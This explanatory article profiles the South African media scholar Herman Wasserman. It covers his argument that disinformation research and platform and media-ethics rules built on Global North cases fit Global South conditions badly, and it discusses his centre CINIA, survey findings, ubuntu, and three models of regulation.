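# Herman Wasserman on African and Global South perspectives in AI governance

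## Who Herman Wasserman is and what he argues

Herman Wasserman is a South African media scholar who studies journalism, media ethics and disinformation, mostly in Africa. He is professor of journalism at Stellenbosch University, near Cape Town, where he chairs the Department of Journalism and directs the Centre for Information Integrity in Africa (CINIA), which studies and tries to counter false and harmful content online. His central argument is that researchers and regulators build theories and rules on cases from the Global North (Europe and North America), then apply them to Global South societies with other languages, histories and media, where they fit badly. The Global South covers the regions outside Europe and North America, which mostly have lower incomes and are often politically or culturally marginalized. He first made this argument about the ethics of journalism, then applied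 it to social media companies and, in the last few years, to AI.

### Career and books

Wasserman studied literature and journalism at Stellenbosch and worked as a journalist for the publisher Media24 before he became an academic. According to Stellenbosch University's *Herman Wasserman new chair of Journalism at SU* (2022), he received his doctorate in 2000 and taught in the journalism department there from 2002 to 2007. He also held posts at Sheffield and Newcastle in Britain, at Rhodes University in South Africa, and at the University of Cape Town, where he directed the Centre for Film and Media Studies from 2015 to 2020. He returned to Stellenbosch as chair of journalism in January 2023.

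He is the chief editor of two academic journals, *African Journalism Studies* and the *Annals of the International Communication Association*. The Social Science Research Council's profile *Herman Wasserman* also lists him as an expert member of the International Panel on the Information Environment, an international body of researchers. The first journal covers a region, and the second belongs to an international association for the whole discipline. The editorships are relevant to his argument because they give him some say over which African research is published as African research and which as research on the media in general.

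Wasserman wrote three of his main books alone, according to his author page at The Conversation: *Tabloid Journalism in South Africa* (2010), *Media, Geopolitics, and Power* (2018) and *The Ethics of Engagement* (2020), on media and conflict in African democracies. He co-edited others, including *Media Ethics Beyond Borders* with Stephen Ward, *Disinformation in the Global South* (2022) with Dani Madrid-Morales, and *WhatsApp in the World* (2025) with Sahana Udupa. Most of his work on disinformation is also collaborative, so the credit for its ideas is shared.

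### The argument

Wasserman's argument combines a claim about research with a claim about rules, and the two need different evidence. On research, he wrote in *Resisting Information Disorder in the Global South*, a proposal for an earlier project, that the study of information disorder "remains dominated by examples, case studies, and models from the Global North". On rules, Ncube, Wasserman and Seward (2026) wrote in the opening chapter of *Information Disorder and Resilience in the Global South* that regulatory frameworks "cannot merely be imported from other regions".

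The claim about research is linked to the claim about rules by the idea that such measures depend on conditions their designers could take for granted. Without that idea, the second claim does not follow from the first, since a rule written in Brussels might work well in Nairobi even if nobody had ever studied Nairobi. In an interview with the University of Cape Town (2022), Wasserman said that fact-checking does little good if citizens have no access to free media and the press cannot operate freely. Ncube and colleagues, drawing on work by Madrid-Morales and Wasserman, warn that a media literacy course designed for one place can fail in another because pupils lack devices, mobile data, electricity or support at home. In both cases the measure itself may be sound, but a researcher who looked only at places where the necessary conditions hold would have no reason to notice them.

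The word "merely" matters in that sentence about imported frameworks, because Ncube and colleagues do not reject foreign models. They name the European Union's Code of Practice on Disinformation as a prominent example of co-regulation, in which the state sets the framework and companies carry it out under independent oversight. They expect it to inform debates in Latin America and Africa about how to adapt the approach. Their position is easy to defend but somewhat less distinctive than it first sounds, since few people would argue for copying a foreign law word for word. People disagree instead about how much has to change and who decides.

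In *Disinformation in the Global South*, Wasserman and Madrid-Morales (2022) point out that rumour, propaganda and coordinated political deception were part of life in many Southern countries long before Northern scholars made disinformation a research field. They conclude that readers elsewhere can learn from how those countries responded. This is in slight tension with the warning about imports, because if other regions can learn from the South, borrowing between regions cannot be wrong in itself. The most consistent reading is that borrowing works in either direction if someone first checks whether the local conditions match.

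The same reasoning connects his three subjects. On ethics, Wasserman told the University of Cape Town that responsible journalism is "responsive to context", and that reporters should see the public as helping to produce journalism, not only as a market. On platforms, the company-run services where users publish and share content, the outsiders who set the standards are firms rather than ethicists. Ncube and colleagues describe rules and payment systems that foreign companies set and people elsewhere must accept, which some scholars call digital colonialism. They add that content moderation, the companies' decisions to remove, label or limit posts, works poorly for local languages and idiom. On AI, they ask that the data behind fact-checking tools reflect regional languages and cultural references.

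Wasserman has also addressed AI on his own, in a March 2025 talk at Stellenbosch titled "Deepfakes, Chatbots, and Disinformation". According to Stellenbosch University's *Prof Wasserman discuss information integrity at Thought Leader Event 2025* (2025), he proposed regulation, investigative journalism, media literacy and academic research as remedies. He and his colleagues recommend much the same remedies for disinformation on platforms. His work treats AI as a new source of false content and as a tool for fact-checkers and journalists, a use that a 2026 study of newsrooms also examines. Applying his argument to rules for the companies that build AI systems, such as what they must test before release, is an inference from his media work.

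### The terms he uses

The University of Cape Town's account of the 2022 interview described the countries of the Global South as generally poorer, with younger and more fragile democracies, and home to 75% of the world's population. The description does not fit every case. Singapore is richer than most of Europe, but Ncube and colleagues discuss its 2019 law on online falsehoods among their Southern examples. They also acknowledge that the problems they study now appear in countries of every income level and political system.

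A critic could also object that a "Southern" framework would itself be an import if Brazil, Senegal and Sri Lanka differ as much from one another as from France. Wasserman keeps the category because, as he says in a video accompanying DW Akademie's *Tips on how to tackle disinformation in the Global South* (2024), these countries have experiences in common that shape how information circulates in them. According to Ncube and colleagues, these include colonial rule, the upheavals that followed it, and present-day economic inequality between countries. Such shared experiences are a fair reason to compare Southern countries with one another, but they give less support to the idea that one set of rules would suit them all. Wasserman himself asks for responses that take account of each context.

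Decolonial scholars study how colonial power still shapes what counts as knowledge, and they work from the experience of formerly colonised societies. Wasserman's complaint about Northern models overlaps with their work, but a person can share that complaint without taking a decolonial approach. Someone who thinks the field has too few African cases can simply ask for more, while a decolonial scholar would also ask who chose the questions and the theory those cases have to fit.

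That question applies to the main concept in Wasserman's own recent work. Information disorder means the spread of false, misleading or harmful information, and the scheme behind the term comes from a report that Claire Wardle and Hossein Derakhshan wrote in 2017 for the Council of Europe. It has three parts:

- *Misinformation* is false information that someone shares without meaning harm. A man forwards a false warning about a vaccine to his family because he believes it.
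- *Disinformation* is false information that someone spreads knowingly in order to mislead or harm. A campaign worker invents a notice that a polling station has moved, so that a rival's supporters will go to the wrong place.
- *Malinformation* is genuine information that someone uses to do damage. A journalist's opponents publish her home address, a practice with its own name, doxxing.

The definitions have shifted even within Wasserman's projects. The University of Cape Town's *Groundbreaking study led by UCT’s Prof Herman Wasserman maps fight against information* (2022) says malinformation could be "factual or false" and includes deepfakes, which are fabricated images, video or audio, among its examples. Ncube and colleagues restrict the word to genuine information, so a malicious deepfake would count as disinformation. Wasserman has also used the umbrella term more loosely. His own article,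 *Lessons from the global South on how to counter harmful information* (2022), lists rumours, hate speech, conspiracy theories and organised deception, though hate speech need not contain a false statement.

A more serious weakness, which Ncube and colleagues acknowledge other scholars have raised, is that the scheme assumes the sharer's intent can be known. A CINIA investigation shows how hard that can be. The centre's researchers worked with the analysts Murmur Intelligence and the Polish journalist Tadeusz Michrowski to investigate Visegrád24, a Central European news aggregator. In its newsletter, CINIA accuses the outlet of fuelling the worldwide spread of a "white genocide" narrative about South Africa, with the help of Polish state money. Investigators can trace funding and follow posts across borders, but it is much harder to prove whether the people who run an outlet believe what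 they publish. Under the definitions above, that belief decides which label a false story gets. The label can also change as the story spreads, because a reader who believes it and passes it on unchanged is spreading misinformation.

This is a nuisance for researchers but a bigger problem for legislators, because a law against disinformation must either require proof of intent, which prosecutors will seldom have, or drop the requirement and cover honest mistakes. Applying the definitions to chatbots adds another difficulty, because a chatbot can produce a false answer that no person intended or even knew about. Ncube and colleagues still prefer the scheme to "fake news", a phrase often used to attack critical journalism, and they value it for covering a wider range of harm.

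### CINIA and its international project

CINIA is named after information integrity, which means that people can get accurate, reliable information and speak freely. The centre was new in early 2025 and held its first large event that July, a two-day summit with more than 40 participants, including fact-checkers, editors, South Africa's electoral commission and Meta. Stellenbosch University's *First-of-its-kind summit hosted by SU’s Centre for Information Integrity in Africa* (2025) lists AI among the first day's topics, along with cyber security and international regulation.

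Its largest project is a three-year study funded by Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC), a public body that also funded Wasserman's earlier international studies of information disorder. The grant is worth more than R20 million, a little over US$1 million. The Knysna-Plett Herald reported the award in 2025, and the project began in January 2026, according to Stellenbosch University's *Grant of over R20 million for CINIA* (2026). Wasserman is the principal investigator. The partners are research organisations, activists and practitioners from Asia, Latin America, Africa and the Middle East. Their topics are disinformation, media literacy, technology-facilitated gender-based violence, investigative journalism and generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video on request.

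The project opened with a week-long planning workshop in Stellenbosch. Partners presented their current work, discussed how to define information integrity and looked for gaps in the research. One partner was 'Gbenga Sesan, who heads Paradigm Initiative, a digital rights organisation in Lagos. In Stellenbosch University's *CINIA convenes IDRC partner's summit* (2026), Wasserman explained that CINIA would draw research themes from the discussions, the partners would respond with concrete proposals, and CINIA would help to fund and publicise the joint projects. He favours this approach because, he argues, researchers, journalists and activists have so far worked in "isolated silos", which weakens each separate effort.

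Generative AI is only one of several topics in the plan. The university describes the aim as "responsible use", which suggests a focus on the people and organisations that use the tools more than the companies that build them. In his announcement of the project, Wasserman's demands on companies are for "greater responsibility from major technology platforms". Some platform companies now also develop AI models, so the two subjects may well overlap, but the published plans do not set out a programme on AI regulation.

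Wasserman's own argument gives reason to question this funding, because the IDRC, a Northern government body, is paying for research meant to reduce the influence of Northern models. Ruhiya Seward, one of the three editors of the 2026 volume, also works for the IDRC. As safeguards, the partners write their own proposals, and the volume carries a notice that its views are not necessarily the funder's. Dependence is still a risk. Ncube and colleagues describe it among fact-checkers, many of whom rely on foreign donors and lost support when American aid money disappeared in 2025.

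CINIA's most visible work later in 2026 concerned South Africa's local government elections. CINIA (2026) announced that it had joined the Partnership on Information Integrity in Elections, a coalition that, according to Moxii Africa's *PIIE*, includes civil society, news media, technology platforms and state bodies. The centre also planned monthly articles with the news site Daily Maverick, and the journalist Janet Heard wrote the first. In August, Heard (2026) reported in *Elections and the information integrity crisis* that the South African Human Rights Commission had warned about disinformation ahead of the 4 November vote. The commission recommended, among other measures, holding platforms accountable and supporting independent public interest media.

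Wasserman also studies coalitions of this kind. In *How civil society coalition-building affects information integrity during elections* (2026), Madrid-Morales, Wasserman and colleagues studied them in elections held between 2022 and 2024 in the Democratic Republic of Congo, Kenya, Senegal and South Africa. Wasserman's 2026 volume with Ncube and Seward came out of the earlier IDRC project. The new project appears to have published no findings by early December 2026.

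## Whose values can count as universal in media ethics

A news report can reach readers in dozens of countries within minutes, but journalists usually follow a code of ethics drawn up by a national press council or association. Stephen Ward, a Canadian media ethicist, and Wasserman asked in *Media Ethics Beyond Borders* (2008) whether journalism has universal values that could support a wider code, and how such a code could do justice to cultural and economic differences. The book's ten chapters grew out of a three-day meeting at Stellenbosch in March 2007, and the contributors do not all agree.

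A "universal" code of media ethics may turn out to be a Western one. In *Have Ethics, Will Travel*, an essay for the Center for Journalism Ethics in Wisconsin, Wasserman observed that South Africa's post-apartheid press codes largely followed foreign models, such as those of the BBC and the Society of Professional Journalists in the United States. Ward recounts the political history of this worry in *Global Media Ethics*. In the 1970s, non-aligned countries campaigned through UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural agency, for a new world information order because they thought Western media threatened their cultures. Opponents suspected an attempt to control the press, and the United States and Britain left UNESCO in the 1980s. Anyone who proposes global principles therefore has to reassure both countries that fear Western dominance and journalists who fear state control.

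### Ward's case for global principles

Ward's case rests on the effects of journalism. A biased report can incite one ethnic group against another or help push a country into war, and the people who suffer may live far from the newsroom. He therefore wants journalists to serve the citizens of the world rather than mainly their own nation. This would change the meaning of familiar standards such as impartiality, which has usually meant fairness between rival groups at home. Ward would extend it to disputes between the journalist's own country and others. He was disturbed that some news organisations gave up independent reporting so quickly when the Iraq War began in 2003.

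Ward treats ethics as something people construct by deliberating fairly and trying to agree on rules, so every culture need not already hold these principles. He thinks universal consent would be too much to ask, so it would be enough for most major journalism associations and news organisations to accept the result. In MediaShift (2013) he added that norms have always changed with social and technological conditions, and that disagreement over them is healthy. A weakness of this method is that the agreement will tend to reflect the views of rich countries if they have more of the large associations and news organisations.

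In the book's opening chapter, the American ethicist Clifford Christians instead looks for values that cultures already share, and finds human dignity, truth and non-violence. Wasserman's chapter, "Media Ethics and Human Dignity in the Postcolony", discusses dignity.

### What dignity requires after apartheid

In a 2008 summary of the book, Ward gives the chapter's thesis. People have to interpret supposedly universal values such as dignity locally, while bearing in mind the global power relations that connect those who make, consume and appear in the news. Wasserman developed the reasoning in *Journalism in a New Democracy*, his inaugural lecture at Rhodes University in 2012, and in *Listening past difference* (2015). It has five steps:

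1. Respect for human life recurs across cultures. Wasserman takes this from Christians and Kaarle Nordenstreng, who call it a "protonorm", a basic value that different societies express in different ways. Dignity, truth-telling and avoiding harm follow from it.
2. A value this general does not tell a reporter what to do, so its meaning depends partly on history. South Africa's Constitution protects dignity because a racist system had denied it to most of the population.
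3. Inequality outlasted apartheid. Journalists still quote people with money and authority, and they talk about the poor more than they let them speak.
4. A newspaper can therefore obey its code and avoid harming anyone while it ignores much of the country.
5. Dignity must then require more than restraint. Journalists have to take seriously the stories of people whom the press has ignored.

Wasserman's own experience supports the fourth step. He grew up in an Afrikaans suburb in the 1980s with newspapers that were professional in style but did not tell him what was really happening in South Africa. He learned more from dissident Afrikaans novelists and poets. In the lecture he borrows the economist Amartya Sen's distinction between the rules and institutions of justice and the lives people actually lead under them. Judged by those lives, journalism could fail most citizens even if a press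 council worked perfectly.

The conclusion is less specific to former colonies than the chapter's title suggests. A Chicago newspaper that ignored the city's poorest districts would fail the same test, and Wasserman extends the argument to the whole world. The duty therefore looks universal, though the press has neglected different people in different places.

He gives an example from a Cape Town newsroom. A senior journalist told him about a reporter who was investigating toilets in the informal settlements of Khayelitsha, a township on the edge of the city. She wanted to go beyond the official figures on toilets per person, servicing and complaints. A family in a shack told her they were lucky to have a portable toilet. When the father used it, his daughters covered their heads with a blanket to give him privacy. Then he fell ill, and they had to sit under the blanket for hours and miss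 their favourite soap opera. Wasserman argues that a story like this is more likely than statistics to make middle-class readers feel empathy, and that listening to the family was itself an act of compassion.

Another editor might cut those details out of respect for the same man's dignity, since they expose a sick person's most private moments to strangers. Molefe and Ngcongo, who answer Wasserman's work with an African conception of dignity, conclude that reality dating shows have a duty not to humiliate people, which would give the editor some support. Wasserman is aware of this danger. In *Ethics as 'public' and 'relational'*, a paper on teaching journalism, he and his Rhodes colleague Rod Amner describe a well-meaning Canadian film about a poor family whose community ridiculed them after the broadcast. The film board responded by making films with poor communities instead of about them.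 By that standard, the Khayelitsha story respects the family only if they had some say in how the reporter told it, and Wasserman does not say whether they did.

### Open ethics and listening

In 2010 Ward and Wasserman proposed an "open ethics", which, as Wasserman and Amner describe it, would give audiences a more direct say in the norms of journalism. Professionals had written journalism's ethics codes, but new technology had blurred the line between producers and consumers of news. A later article by Ward and Wasserman linked open ethics to listening.

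Openness achieves little where few people can take part. In Grahamstown, where Wasserman and Amner taught, most residents could not afford the local newspaper, which cost about 35 British pence, or the airtime to read news online. An invitation to comment on a website would have reached mainly people who were already well served. Under the ethics of listening, journalists are responsible for reaching those who are left out.

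For Wasserman, listening means that journalists leave the office, spend time in communities and hear people where they already speak. He distrusts the phrase "giving voice to the voiceless" because it often lets people speak only in a role the journalist has chosen, such as the striking miner. Journalists must also accept that their assumptions may be wrong and that they may be part of the problem. Listening also requires language skills. Over 85% of local people spoke isiXhosa, but it was the first language of fewer than 15% of first-year journalism students. From 2012, the journalism school required students who planned to major in journalism to take a year of isiXhosa.

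Listening in this sense goes further than consultation, in which an institution usually chooses the questions, collects the answers and decides what to keep. When South Africa's Press Council and Press Freedom Commission held public hearings on press regulation, Wasserman praised the effort but thought better procedures would not be enough. He wanted citizens to help set the agenda and journalists to give up some control over it.

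His best evidence that listening matters comes from Marikana, where police shot dead 34 striking mineworkers in August 2012. The first footage the world saw came from cameras behind the police. Field research by the sociologist Peter Alexander and his colleagues then suggested that other officers, out of the cameras' view, had fired most of the shots. Journalists ignored these findings until the photojournalist Greg Marinovich investigated and largely confirmed them. Marinovich said that better coverage depended more on paying attention to what people were saying than on having a team of reporters. Listening made the coverage more accurate in this case, so even editors who don't care about compassion have a reason to value it.

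### Postcolonial critique and the scholar's own position

Wasserman developed much of this thinking with Shakuntala Rao, a media scholar based in the United States. Both use postcolonial theory to examine how colonial power still shapes ideas that people present as neutral. In *The glocalization of journalism ethics* (2008), Wasserman and Rao studied South Africa and India and described how global norms change local journalism and how local journalists change those norms as they use them. The African Editors' Forum, founded in 2003, proposed an African code of ethics when South African journalists were still working under codes modeled on American and British ones.

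Rao's chapter in the 2008 book recommends combining Western theories with local traditions and religious life. Wasserman does something similar, since his account of listening relies heavily on the American ethics-of-care scholar Carol Gilligan, the British sociologist Nick Couldry and Tanja Dreher, who works in Australia.

Wasserman's questions about whose values count also invite questions about his own right to speak, which Milton and Mano raised in a long interview for their 2025 book *African Media and Communication*. He described himself as a white South African and a member of an elite. He said his knowledge of the tabloid readers he had interviewed was partial and his presence might have changed what they said. Some students at the University of Cape Town, where he then taught, would have called him part of the problem, while some Afrikaans literary circles thought him too radical.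 People at international conferences probably saw him as an African voice. He tries to keep his position in mind "without being paralysed by it".

The interview also covers the geopolitics of knowledge, or how global power affects whose research counts. Wasserman wants Northern scholars to take African experience seriously. He is just as critical of South African media research, which he finds inward-looking, and says colleagues elsewhere on the continent often know more about his country than he knows about theirs. He sees much in common between postcolonial and decolonial scholarship, but notes critics found postcolonial theory too textual and too comfortable in elite universities. The student protests that began in Cape Town in 2015 made the issues concrete for him. A student might, for example, miss class because the trains were late or there was no food.

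### The charge of relativism

Relativism is the view that a moral claim is true only for the society that believes it. If each society may decide what dignity means, a government could define it to permit jailing reporters, and outsiders would have no grounds to object. Wasserman regards relativism as a major problem in global media ethics and adopts protonorms partly to avoid it. On his account, the same norm applies to everyone, but meeting it takes different conduct in different places.

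This reply works only if the shared norm rules something out. In *Have Ethics, Will Travel*, Wasserman discusses Cameroon, where journalists commonly accept *gombo*, payments or favours in return for friendly coverage. He cites the researcher Lilian Ndangam, who suggests that such payments may be more a way to survive severe hardship than a wilful breach of ethics. One can accept that poverty makes the journalist less blameworthy and still hold that hidden payments deceive readers. A universal norm of truth-telling is compatible with that judgment, but not with the view that the payments are simply ethical in Cameroon. Wasserman does not choose between these positions in the essay, but his reply depends on the first.

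In *Cultural Pluralism and Media Ethics*, the philosopher Thaddeus Metz rejects relativism because it implies that most nineteenth-century Americans were right to think interracial marriage immoral. But he places Rao and Wasserman close to Clifford Christians, and argues that the values Christians proposes are neither universal nor specific enough to settle real disputes. For instance, most Western ethicists think the media should support democracy, and many African traditions suggest the same, but major strands of Islamic and Confucian thought would give power to people with religious learning or a higher place in a hierarchy. Metz suggests looking for principles that most long-standing cultures could reasonably accept even though they do not hold them yet, which is closer to Ward's method than to Christians's.

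The objection is serious for Wasserman because his account of dignity includes many democratic values. He wants journalism to help citizens take part in how the state governs them. That is reasonable in South Africa, whose Constitution already commits it to democratic government, but someone who rejects democracy could accept the word "dignity" without accepting the democratic values he includes in it.

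### Ubuntu and its misuse

Some African scholars and editors have proposed ubuntu as a basis for media ethics. The idea comes from a Zulu maxim that a person is a person through other persons. Under this ethic, reporters should see themselves as members of a community and treat everyone as a source of knowledge, including people without official standing.

Pieter Fourie, a South African communication scholar, questions ubuntu as a basis for media ethics in his chapter of *Media Ethics Beyond Borders* and in a related article, *Moral philosophy as the foundation of normative media theory* (2007). He argues that its supporters idealise traditional values in societies that have since changed, and he doubts that those values are distinctively African. He also notes that the apartheid authorities used Christian nationalism as a moral philosophy to rally a patriotic press behind the Afrikaner people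 and fatherland. Fourie concludes that ubuntu could threaten free expression in a similar way, and he prefers an ethics built on diversity and pluralism.

Fourie had seen this kind of pressure firsthand. He told Milton and Mano that he resigned from a government task group on film during apartheid when he realised that its real purpose was propaganda. He also said that if he revised his media textbooks, he would now write from an African perspective, so he and Wasserman disagree less than their chapters suggest.

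Wasserman thinks the criticism is valid against anyone who rejects all Western values, but says it doesn't account for the mixed ethics that journalists practise. In his 2012 lecture he warned that ubuntu can become a "romantic essentialism" that excludes people. Partly to avoid that problem, he and Amner built their courses around the idea of a public rather than ubuntu. He still connected listening with ubuntu in 2015.

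These replies deal with romanticism better than with misuse. A politician can silence critics in the name of dignity as easily as in the name of ubuntu. Wasserman notes that many African countries have "insult laws" that protect officials in the name of dignity, and he wants to reclaim the word from such politicians. His argument implies, though he does not state it as a rule, that if dignity matters because the powerful denied it to others, it should protect people on the margins before it protects presidents. Some cases will still be hard, including one he mentions, *The Spear*, Brett Murray's 2012 painting of President Jacob Zuma with his genitals exposed. Zuma held the highest office in the country, but he was also a Black man who had lived under a system that denied his dignity.

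### Who decides when people still disagree

Journalists can listen carefully to two groups and find that they want opposite things. To address this, Wasserman and Amner draw on Tanni Haas, a theorist of public journalism, a movement that tries to involve citizens in choosing what the news covers. Haas thinks journalists should keep the final say over what they publish, because otherwise they could not criticise the community or report its conflicts. Wasserman and Amner add that in South Africa the Constitution can set the limits, and that journalists should oppose hanging murderers or burning books even if most citizens wanted to do so.

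This answer is clear, but it makes open ethics less open, because professionals keep a veto even as the public gains influence over the agenda. It is also a national answer to what began as a global problem, since journalists in different countries have no world constitution to appeal to.

A dispute over the old South African flag shows how much the Constitution matters. In 2019 the country's Equality Court ruled that gratuitous display of the apartheid-era flag was hate speech. Wasserman supported the ruling because he thinks free expression has to be balanced against dignity and equality. By his account, the media scholar Cherian George disagreed, arguing that banning such symbols hardens the far right. More listening might have helped the two men understand each other, but a court had to settle the dispute.

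Agreement does not guarantee action either. In 2011 Rhodes students helped local teenagers make short documentaries, and one teenager exposed illegal beatings by teachers at Mary Waters High School. The headmaster played the problem down, then promised to enforce the ban. The film went to the mayor and drew more than 4,200 views on YouTube. The next year, 210 first-year students each worked with a pupil from the school, and several heard that the beatings had continued. One student wanted to press her partner for details but stopped, because the girl was a minor and could have got into serious trouble. Wasserman and Amner admit they did not do enough for the pupils who had confided in the students. They concluded that a problem found in thousands of schools probably needed government action.

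## Why he says platform rules must fit local conditions

Wasserman argues that platform rules must fit local conditions because the reasons false information spreads differ from place to place. He and his co-authors think lies take hold because of how a country's press, economy and politics developed, so they don't think companies can solve the problem just by removing lies under much the same rule everywhere. Ncube and colleagues give the fullest version of this structural account in their May 2026 volume, though parts of it go back to Wasserman's earlier work.

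### The structural account, link by link

In Wasserman's account, colonial governments, and later many independent ones, controlled the press, so people learned to distrust it and to get their news from one another. Independent outlets that might have won back their trust were short of money, and foreign platforms then took much of the advertising. Those platforms rank posts by how much attention they attract, which favours outrage over accuracy. Dangerous posts often stay up when they are in languages that few moderators read.

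No study tests the whole argument, and some steps have much better evidence than others. The first step is mostly historical. Wasserman explained it to the journalist Raphaëlle Derome in *Disinformation in Africa*, a 2024 magazine article. Under colonial rule, the authorities controlled journalism, and people responded with rumours, popular songs, humour and satire. States kept tight control of information after independence, and he says Africans still mistrust even independent outlets. Surveys can show that trust is low today, but not that colonial rule is the reason.

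The figures for the link about money come from Latin America, where Ncube and colleagues report that companies such as Google and Meta take 60–80% of digital advertising. They say foreign platforms dominate African advertising too, but give no comparable figure. A share of digital advertising also doesn't measure how much of that money newspapers would otherwise have earned. Some of the damage has local causes as well. Only 39% of Brazilians say they trust the media, and Ncube and colleagues attribute this partly to the conglomerates that dominate it, which have interests in telecommunications and agribusiness.

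The best evidence about ranking comes from inside Facebook. In the volume's chapter on political economy, Scott Timcke and Zara Schroeder of the think tank Research ICT Africa cite internal research leaked by the whistleblower Frances Haugen, which revealed that the company knowingly amplified divisive or misleading posts because they kept people on the site longer. But WhatsApp has no ranked feed and shows messages in the order they arrive. African students have told Wasserman and his colleagues that they see the most false information there, so something other than ranking must be spreading it.

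The evidence on moderation comes mainly from disasters. Ncube and colleagues point to Myanmar, where Facebook's failure to deal with hate speech contributed to violence against the Rohingya, and Timcke and Schroeder point to the company's slow response during the war in Ethiopia's Tigray region. These cases show that neglect can be deadly, but not how much worse moderation is in one language than in another, and outsiders have little data on that. Udupa and Wasserman (2025) point out in *WhatsApp in the World* that researchers cannot check how Facebook reached its figure of 0.05–0.06% for the prevalence of hate speech in early 2021. A worldwide average could also hide a very bad record in a single language, such as Tigrinya.

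### Digital colonialism

The later links in the chain make up digital colonialism. Timcke and Schroeder extend this idea from posts and advertising to cables and data centres. Google's Equiano cable from Portugal to South Africa improves connections, but Google owns it, and long contracts can keep foreign firms in control of such infrastructure for decades.

Udupa and Wasserman describe Meta's Free Basics programme as a cheaper way to gain control. It won users in poorer countries by giving them free internet access built around Meta's own services, with limited access to others. Mobile operators in several countries also sell plans that don't charge for data used on WhatsApp and Facebook. People on these plans can receive a rumour for free but may have to pay to open a website that debunks it.

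The word "colonialism" can mislead if it suggests that all the power is foreign. Brazil's old media dynasties are domestic, and national governments order internet shutdowns. American companies also dominate the platform market in Europe, so foreign ownership alone doesn't set the South apart. Bargaining power probably matters more. Timcke and Schroeder note that platforms rely on workers in the South, which could give governments some leverage if they coordinate to keep companies from moving the work to another country. They also mention that Amazon's cloud business began accepting naira after resistance in Nigeria.

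### What audiences told the researchers

Wasserman and Dani Madrid-Morales began surveying people in Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa in 2018, so their figures describe an earlier period of social media. They reused questions that the Pew Research Center had asked Americans in 2016. *Study sheds light on scourge of fake news in Africa*, published in The Conversation, reported early results from 755 people. Almost half of the Kenyans said they often saw political stories they thought were completely made up. Between 1% and 3% of respondents in the three countries said they had never seen such a story, compared with 12% in the United States. Among Kenyans, 38% said they had shared a story that turned out to be made up, as did 35% of South Africans, 28% of Nigerians and 16% of Americans.

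The gap with the United States is less certain than it looks. The surveys were two years apart, and "fake news" became a common phrase in between. The African respondents were online and probably more urban and middle-class than their countries' populations as a whole. In a 2019 British survey, 42.8% of social media users admitted sharing false or inaccurate news, a higher share than in any of the three African countries.

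The full survey had two waves and 1,847 respondents, most of them highly educated. Among them, 29% of Kenyans, 25% of South Africans and 18% of Nigerians said they had shared a political story they thought at the time was made up. The early results had put both Nigerians and Kenyans at about a quarter, so small differences between countries probably mean little.

The finding about trust also narrowed. The early article said that people who believed they saw more fake news trusted the media less, but in the 2019 paper Wasserman and Madrid-Morales reported a significant relationship only in South Africa. Even there, the effect could run in either direction, because someone who already distrusts journalists will call more of their work fake. More than two-thirds of respondents in each country gave the public a large share of the responsibility for stopping false news, ahead of social media companies,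 with governments last.

In *Motivations for Sharing Misinformation*, Madrid-Morales, Wasserman and colleagues (2021) later examined why people share such stories. Between August 2019 and January 2020, they held 12 discussion groups with 94 university students in Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa, Zambia and Zimbabwe. They showed the students hoaxes about Chinese plastic rice and mobile phone radiation, then a fabricated political story from their own country. The two common motives for sharing were civic duty and fun. A Zambian student argued that passing on a false warning about the rice would harm no one, while a true one could save lives. A Zimbabwean student said that a political story forwarded as a joke needed no checking.

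This matters for platform rules because labelling a story "false" may not stop people from sharing it if they already suspect it is false. In the discussions, students hardly mentioned state television as a preferred source, but many named private newspapers and broadcasters they trusted, and the researchers found no general hostility to the media. These findings fit the idea that state control creates distrust better than Wasserman's claim that people mistrust independent outlets too, although 94 students cannot represent six countries.

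### What organisations were already doing

In 2022 Wasserman's IDRC-funded project published a survey of responses to information disorder. Research teams in sub-Saharan Africa, Latin America, Asia, and the Middle East and North Africa studied the organisations and movements working on the problem. In The Conversation, Wasserman listed four types of response: monitoring and fact-checking, legislation, changes to how content is produced and distributed, and education for the people false stories target.

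He noted that these types of activity were similar to those researchers had identified elsewhere, which counts against the idea that the South needs entirely different tools. His more distinctive point is about how organisations combine them. Africa Check and Dubawa link fact-checking with media literacy, and Chequeado in Argentina adds its own investigative journalism. AlSur, a Latin American consortium, connects the quality of information with access to technology and data protection, reasoning that people cannot inform themselves if they can't get online or if the state watches them through platforms. These examples show that such combinations are possible, but mapping activities doesn't establish which ones work best.

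### The 2026 report and three ways to regulate

The 2026 volume also covers the finances of Latin American journalism, media literacy for children, and fact-checking in the Arab world. In one study, the research organisation LIRNEasia followed 90 children aged 11 to 14 and 91 parents in Sri Lanka for a year, after a local group adapted an online safety course from Google. Children remembered how to make strong passwords, but harder habits, such as comparing several sources, faded. The adapted course did some good, and its main weakness was that schools did not reinforce it.

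Ncube and colleagues compare three forms of regulation:

| Form | Who makes and applies the rules | Example | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| State regulation | The government, through law | Singapore's 2019 law, under which ministers can order corrections or removals | Officials censor their critics |
| Self-regulation | The platform | Meta's fact-checking partnerships | The company drops the rules when they no longer suit it |
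| Co-regulation | The state and companies together, under independent oversight | The European Union's Code of Practice on Disinformation | The overseer lacks independence or expertise |

They treat co-regulation as a possible compromise, and Ncube prefers it to the other two in the closing chapter. Their African example is the Praia Declaration of September 2025, which came out of a regional conference on information integrity in West Africa and the Sahel. It sets out principles on human rights, transparency, accountability, free expression and access to information. Fourteen West African ministers signed the accompanying policy framework.

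According to the volume's notes, Timcke and Schroeder's institute, Research ICT Africa, advised on that framework under a no-bid contract from UNESCO, so some of the declaration's supporters here helped to shape it. The declaration is also still a statement of principles, whereas co-regulation requires a regulator that can make companies comply. Timcke and Schroeder say that African regulators often lack the expertise, money and legal authority to force compliance. They make a similar complaint about the African Union's policy on cybersecurity and data protection, which member states are free to ignore.

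Timcke and Schroeder would regulate how platforms make money more than what individuals post. They want users to be able to take their data and contacts to a competitor, and governments to control mergers and tax digital companies where their users live. They also propose a "terms freeze", which would let a regulator block or reverse changes to a platform's terms until the platform stopped exploiting the people who depend on it. Timcke had sounded less keen on this approach in Derome's 2024 article, saying it was better to strengthen institutions than to fight hard to make social networks accountable. Timcke also doubted that partisan videos change many minds. The two positions are compatible, since regulation needs strong institutions, but a government with limited money would still have to decide which to build first.

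Ncube ends the volume with six priorities:

1. Support independent journalism with lasting funding and fair regulation.
2. Change the incentives of platforms as well as dealing with their content.
3. Make moderation and infrastructure more local.
4. Teach media literacy in schools and measure its long-term effects.
5. Strengthen fact-checking networks and link them to literacy programmes.
6. Promote local languages and knowledge.

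The list follows the causal chain quite closely, but Ncube does not rank the priorities or estimate their cost, which makes the list less useful to a country that can afford only one or two.

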